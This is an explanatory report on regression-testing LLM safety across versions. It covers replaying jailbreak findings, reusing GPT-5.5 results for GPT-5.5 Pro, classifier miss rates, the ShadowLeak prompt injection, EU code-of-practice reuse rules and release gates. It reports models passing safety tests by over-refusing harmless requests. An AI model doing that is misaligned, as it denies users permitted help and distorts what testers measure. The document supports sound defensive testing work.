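Occasional reruns can be cheap because they only need to catch large changes. Thirty runs give about a 96% chance of seeing at least one success from an attack that works one time in ten. At 2 cents a run, replaying 400 quiet findings 30 times each would cost $240, not including judging. The team can then run the full number of tests on any finding where the attack succeeds at least once.

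### Passing by refusing everything

A model that refused every request would pass every test in a regression suite. Real models can also do well partly by refusing too often. Zhang and colleagues found that their jailbreaks worked less often on Llama 2 than on most other models, and suggested that it was simply very conservative, since earlier studies had found that it often refused harmless requests. Guardrail models can make the opposite mistake. In the guardrail comparison above, versions of LlamaGuard correctly allowed 97% to 99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones, so reporting either rate alone would be misleading.

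For each important finding, the team should therefore add harmless control requests that resemble the attack. For the fraud finding, one control might ask how to recognise the same scam, and another might use the same fictional framing for an innocent story. If the model refuses the first, it is probably reacting to the subject, and if it refuses the second, it is probably reacting to the framing. Developers should not train on these controls, for the same reason they shouldn't see the hidden variants.

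Suppose a fix cuts the fraud attack from 40 successes in 100 attempts to none, but the model now answers only 20% of harmless questions about scams, down from 95%. Users will complain, and the developer will probably loosen the model's refusals, which could bring the attack back. The team should record the fix as confirmed on replay, but start with a higher estimate of the chance that the attack will resurface and retest it as soon as the refusals change.

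## When can an earlier version's results stand in for new tests?

Safety testers often test something slightly different from the system people use. Before GPT-5.5 launched, SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested two checkpoints (saved copies of a model in development). These differed slightly from the version OpenAI released, so SecureBio planned to rerun its tests on the released model and report any differences. Developers also apply earlier results to new settings, filters and products. Whether that is reasonable depends on what changed and which result they want to reuse.

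### The case for reuse

In the earlier illustration, testing each new configuration means replaying 2,000 findings 300 times each, which costs $12,000 at 2 cents a run. If a developer adds a setting that uses ten times as many tokens, testing that setting alone costs $120,000.

Evaluations also take time. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate length for most evaluations of the gravest risks. A developer that repeated such an evaluation after every change could make about 13 changes a year. Some delays would be dangerous. If criminals are using an attack and the developer has a classifier that blocks it, it would be a mistake to delay deploying the classifier for a month to check that the model still refuses to write insults.

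The argument for reusing earlier results is strongest for changes that don't alter the model's weights. If the weights, the prompt and every setting are the same, the model will produce the same replies with the same probabilities, so an old run is as informative as a new one. For example, a developer that redesigned only its app's payment page would learn almost nothing by rerunning 2,000 attacks.

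### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro

According to its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI usually takes the safety tests of GPT-5.5 as a good guide to the safety of GPT-5.5 Pro. Both products run on one model, but Pro spends extra computing power in parallel when it answers. OpenAI says it tests Pro separately where it judges that the parallel computing could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed.

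| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure practical knowledge relevant to biological threats (expert baseline 80%) | Below the baseline | 81.67% |
| Biochemistry | 32.32% | 39.26% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in web applications | Slightly above earlier models | Slightly above earlier models |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Too high for the test to be informative | Not run |

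Separate tests were worthwhile because, in the first row, Pro passed the expert baseline and GPT-5.5 did not. Reusing GPT-5.5's score would have wrongly placed Pro below the baseline. The difference didn't change OpenAI's precautions, because the company was already treating the whole launch as "High" capability in biology. On biochemistry, Pro scored 8.29 points above GPT-5.4, far short of the 30% jump that OpenAI had decided in advance to investigate further. Skipping the hacking challenges was also sensible, because Pro had little room to improve on GPT-5.5's score.

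The separate Pro results that OpenAI discusses all measure capabilities, not resistance to jailbreaks. The effect of parallel computing on resistance is hard to guess. Suppose a jailbreak works in 1% of single attempts, and a system generates nine independent answers and combines them. If it keeps the most detailed answer, the attacker may get a harmful reply whenever at least one of the nine is harmful, which happens about 8.6% of the time. If it follows the majority, the attack will almost never work. OpenAI doesn't explain in the card how Pro combines its work, so outsiders can't tell whether either case applies. Running a few hundred jailbreak attempts on both settings would be a fairly cheap way to compare their resistance.

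### The case against reuse

A point release can change a model's behavior substantially. In Franco's tests, persuasion worked 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, which is a reason not to assume that an earlier version's assessment applies to a new one.

Reusing earlier results also assumes that somebody knows what changed, and even developers get this wrong. The UK AI Security Institute could not verify the final safeguards for GPT-5.5 because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

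Small losses can also add up. Suppose a developer accepts each new version if its attack success rate is at most 2 percentage points higher than the previous version's. After five updates, the rate could have risen by 10 points even though every update passed. To avoid this, the developer should compare each new version with the last one it tested in full.

### Four kinds of change

Old results on refusals are the least reliable when the weights change. Asif and Amiri found that training a Llama model on school maths problems was enough to make it comply with more than a third of harmful requests. Some other results remain valid whichever model an agent uses, such as tests of ordinary code that limits which files the agent may open.

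When only a classifier changes, the developer can keep part of the old result. If the classifier screens the model's replies, then

attack success rate = share of attempts in which the model complies × share of those replies that the classifier misses.

Suppose the model complies in 40% of attempts and the old classifier misses 2% of the harmful replies, so 0.8% of attempts succeed. If a new classifier misses 6%, the success rate triples to 2.4%. The 40% still holds because the model hasn't changed. The developer can measure the new miss rate by sending stored replies through the new classifier, without running the model again. This doesn't work if the system prompt changes, because that can alter every reply. It also doesn't show how attackers would adapt to the new classifier.

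Another shortcut is to test the model with its safeguards off and treat the result as the worst case for the protected version. This is usually reasonable, but it can fail when a safeguard sends requests to another model. Fable's classifiers pass blocked requests to an older Claude model, so a prompt injection that Fable would have resisted may succeed against the older model.

Changes to how a company runs a model are harder to judge in advance. In tests by Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, running Qwen3-30B with a quarter fewer experts didn't change its attack success rate on plain requests, but the same reduction made one jailbreak work much more often on Qwen1.5-MoE.

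A developer can check a new setup by testing a sample of earlier fixes. Suppose it has 2,000 confirmed fixes, picks 300 at random and replays the attack for each one often enough to notice if it works again. If none does, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of fixes that have failed, or 20 of the 2,000. That may be acceptable for mild findings, but the developer should replay every critical one, because it wouldn't know which fixes had failed.

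New tools can create risks that the old tests could not have revealed. ShadowLeak, for instance, depended on ChatGPT's access to Gmail and the web, so tests of a version without that access could not have exposed it. Removing tools is much safer, and results from the version with more tools will usually still hold.

Test results also depend on an account's permissions. OpenAI gives verified security professionals access to GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work, so results for ordinary accounts don't show what somebody could do with a stolen professional account. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that biological risk evaluations have focused largely on standard deployment and have covered trusted-access programmes like this less consistently.

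### What the EU's rules say

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk", such as the risk of helping with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The Commission released the Act's code for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and CSET calls its safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects these developers to test their models. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act is binding, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models on 2 August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI has outlined how its safety work fits the code.

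The code allows reuse. Developers that sign it "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate to the systemic risks" of the model. They must carry out a full assessment before they put a model on the market, and again if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for considering the risks acceptable. The code's examples include serious incidents, near misses, better evaluation methods, and a material change in the model through "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute" (the computing power used to produce answers).

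If a developer makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Between full assessments, it runs lighter checks, which can be automated, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies. The trigger points might depend on time, training compute or the number of users. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

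These examples cover new weights, new tools and at least some changes to how a model runs. They don't mention a weaker classifier, but the list is not exhaustive. The developer must also state in advance which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its case. If that case depends on a classifier, a material weakening of the classifier should be one of those conditions. Much still depends on the word "materially", and the developer is the first to judge whether it applies.

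The code gives lighter treatment to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the code came out, and there must be no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must meet three conditions for the risk in question. First, the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur. Second, the model scores no higher than the reference on benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. Third, no known differences between the models could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

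| Duty | For a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Developer's own risk assessment before release | Still required, though it can reuse results that remain appropriate |
| Written justification to the AI Office | Required |
| Evaluation by independent outside experts | Not required |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Not required |
| Report update every six months | Not required, if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
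| Public summary of the report | Not required |

The capability benchmarks would probably detect that a model had become better at biology, but they would not detect that it had become easier to jailbreak. Only the condition about known differences covers that second change, and a developer that hasn't rerun its old attacks may not know of any difference. The exemption also removes the outside experts who might have found one. A sensible developer would therefore run its regression suite before claiming that a model is similarly safe.

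GPT-5.5 Pro would have some trouble qualifying on biological risk if GPT-5.5 were the reference. Its biochemistry score was about 7 points higher, so OpenAI would have to argue that the gain was minor and didn't materially increase the risk.

The AI Office also expects more than testing before release. In July 2026 it told the code's signatories that data on how people use a model can be used in the risk assessment, according to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026). If users start giving a chat model control of their email, the developer may need new tests even though it has changed nothing.

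### Testing somebody else's model

Most companies that build on a language model can't see its weights and may not hear about every change. *Test Before You Deploy*, by researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, proposes a way for these companies to test updates. The company first writes a "production contract", a list of measurable requirements for its application. It then groups its tests by type of risk and scores each group separately. A "compatibility gate" compares the scores with the contract and sends any violation for review before the company adopts the update.

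In the researchers' example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its tests on database code, follow the required output format every time and produce no security violations. Separate limits prevent good formatting results from hiding a security failure, which could happen if the results were averaged across the groups.

The researchers tried the method on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times by hand. The models' database and login code stayed stable across versions, while their answers to tasks with a strict output format changed more. For instance, Sonnet 4 wrote one answer in JavaScript instead of Python. The trial shows that separate groups can reveal different problems, but it included no jailbreaks, and the researchers admit they chose their thresholds by intuition.

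Chance could easily explain their most striking result, the Sonnet 4 database function that failed a security test overnight. If a function fails one time in ten, it will pass five runs and then fail at least once in the next five about 24% of the time.

Hidden changes do happen, though. Anthropic reported three faults in 2025, one of which sent up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong place. At that rate, a customer who made five independent requests would have a 42% chance of having none misrouted. With 30 requests, the chance falls to about 0.5%, although a misrouted request won't always produce a visibly bad answer. Spreading the runs over several days helps, because requests sent within a minute of each other may all go to the same servers.

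Customers can protect themselves better by using a fixed, dated version of the model, if the provider offers one, and running their own tests before moving to the next. The fairest comparison is to run the same tests on both versions while both are available. The provider can still change its classifiers or hardware while the version stays fixed, so customers should also rerun their most important tests on a schedule and save the replies, the date and any version identifier they receive. Running 25 tests 30 times each costs $15 at 2 cents a run, so even a small company can afford to do this weekly.

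If a test starts to fail, the customer can go back to an older version, change its prompt or switch the feature off while it investigates. It usually can't establish the cause without the provider's help. The European Commission has opened a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models to report suspected violations by the providers.

### From a successful attack to a release decision

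*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* is aimed at fields such as healthcare, where a company may have to explain to an auditor why it accepted an update. It proposes that people or programs first search for prompts that break the system's rules. The team then sorts the successful prompts and adds some of them to the regression suite as repeatable tests, so continued searching supplies new tests for later versions.

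The framework also matches the amount of testing to the change. A new model provider or a new function might require the full suite and fresh red teaming, while a minor prompt edit might need only selected tests and some monitoring. This is practical, but the size of an edit may not reflect its effect. Fable 5, for example, handled long conversations about self-harm far better with the system prompt from Anthropic's chat app than with no system prompt. Deleting one line from such a prompt could matter more than rewriting the rest, so the team should choose tests based on which fixes depend on the edited text.

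There is little evidence yet on how well the framework works. It draws on experience with a help assistant for clinical research software and gives examples of failures but no failure rates. It sets no specific thresholds, and nobody has evaluated it across several organisations.

A test can't stop a bad update unless somebody has to act on the result. The point at which a team decides whether to release an update, often called a release gate, needs a named owner with the authority to stop the update, preferably someone whose job doesn't depend on shipping it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies a similar principle at company level. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Under the code's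 recommended arrangement, the executive who monitors risk management can't also run research or product development.

The team should also set the gate's threshold before seeing the results. For example, it might block an update if any critical attack works even once in 300 runs, or if a less serious attack works more often than its own limit allows. A missing result should count as unfinished work, neither a pass nor a failure. This rule would have prevented the mistake in Khan and colleagues' gate.

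Strict thresholds can block updates that make the system safer. If a critical attack still works once in 1,000 attempts, the rule above will block about 26% of updates. With ten such attacks, it will block about 95%. The team could allow a slightly higher attack success rate, but for critical findings it may prefer to keep the strict rule and make exceptions openly.

An exception should identify the finding, its measured success rate, the person who approved the release and the reasons. If the update is an urgent repair, the record should also set a date for the skipped tests. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the law doesn't make developers disclose choices such as when to stop testing. The code partly addresses this by requiring developers that sign it to keep track of their key decisions on risk and show them to the AI Office on request, but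 the public may never see them. Each exception should expire with the version it covers, so that somebody has to make the decision again for the next one.
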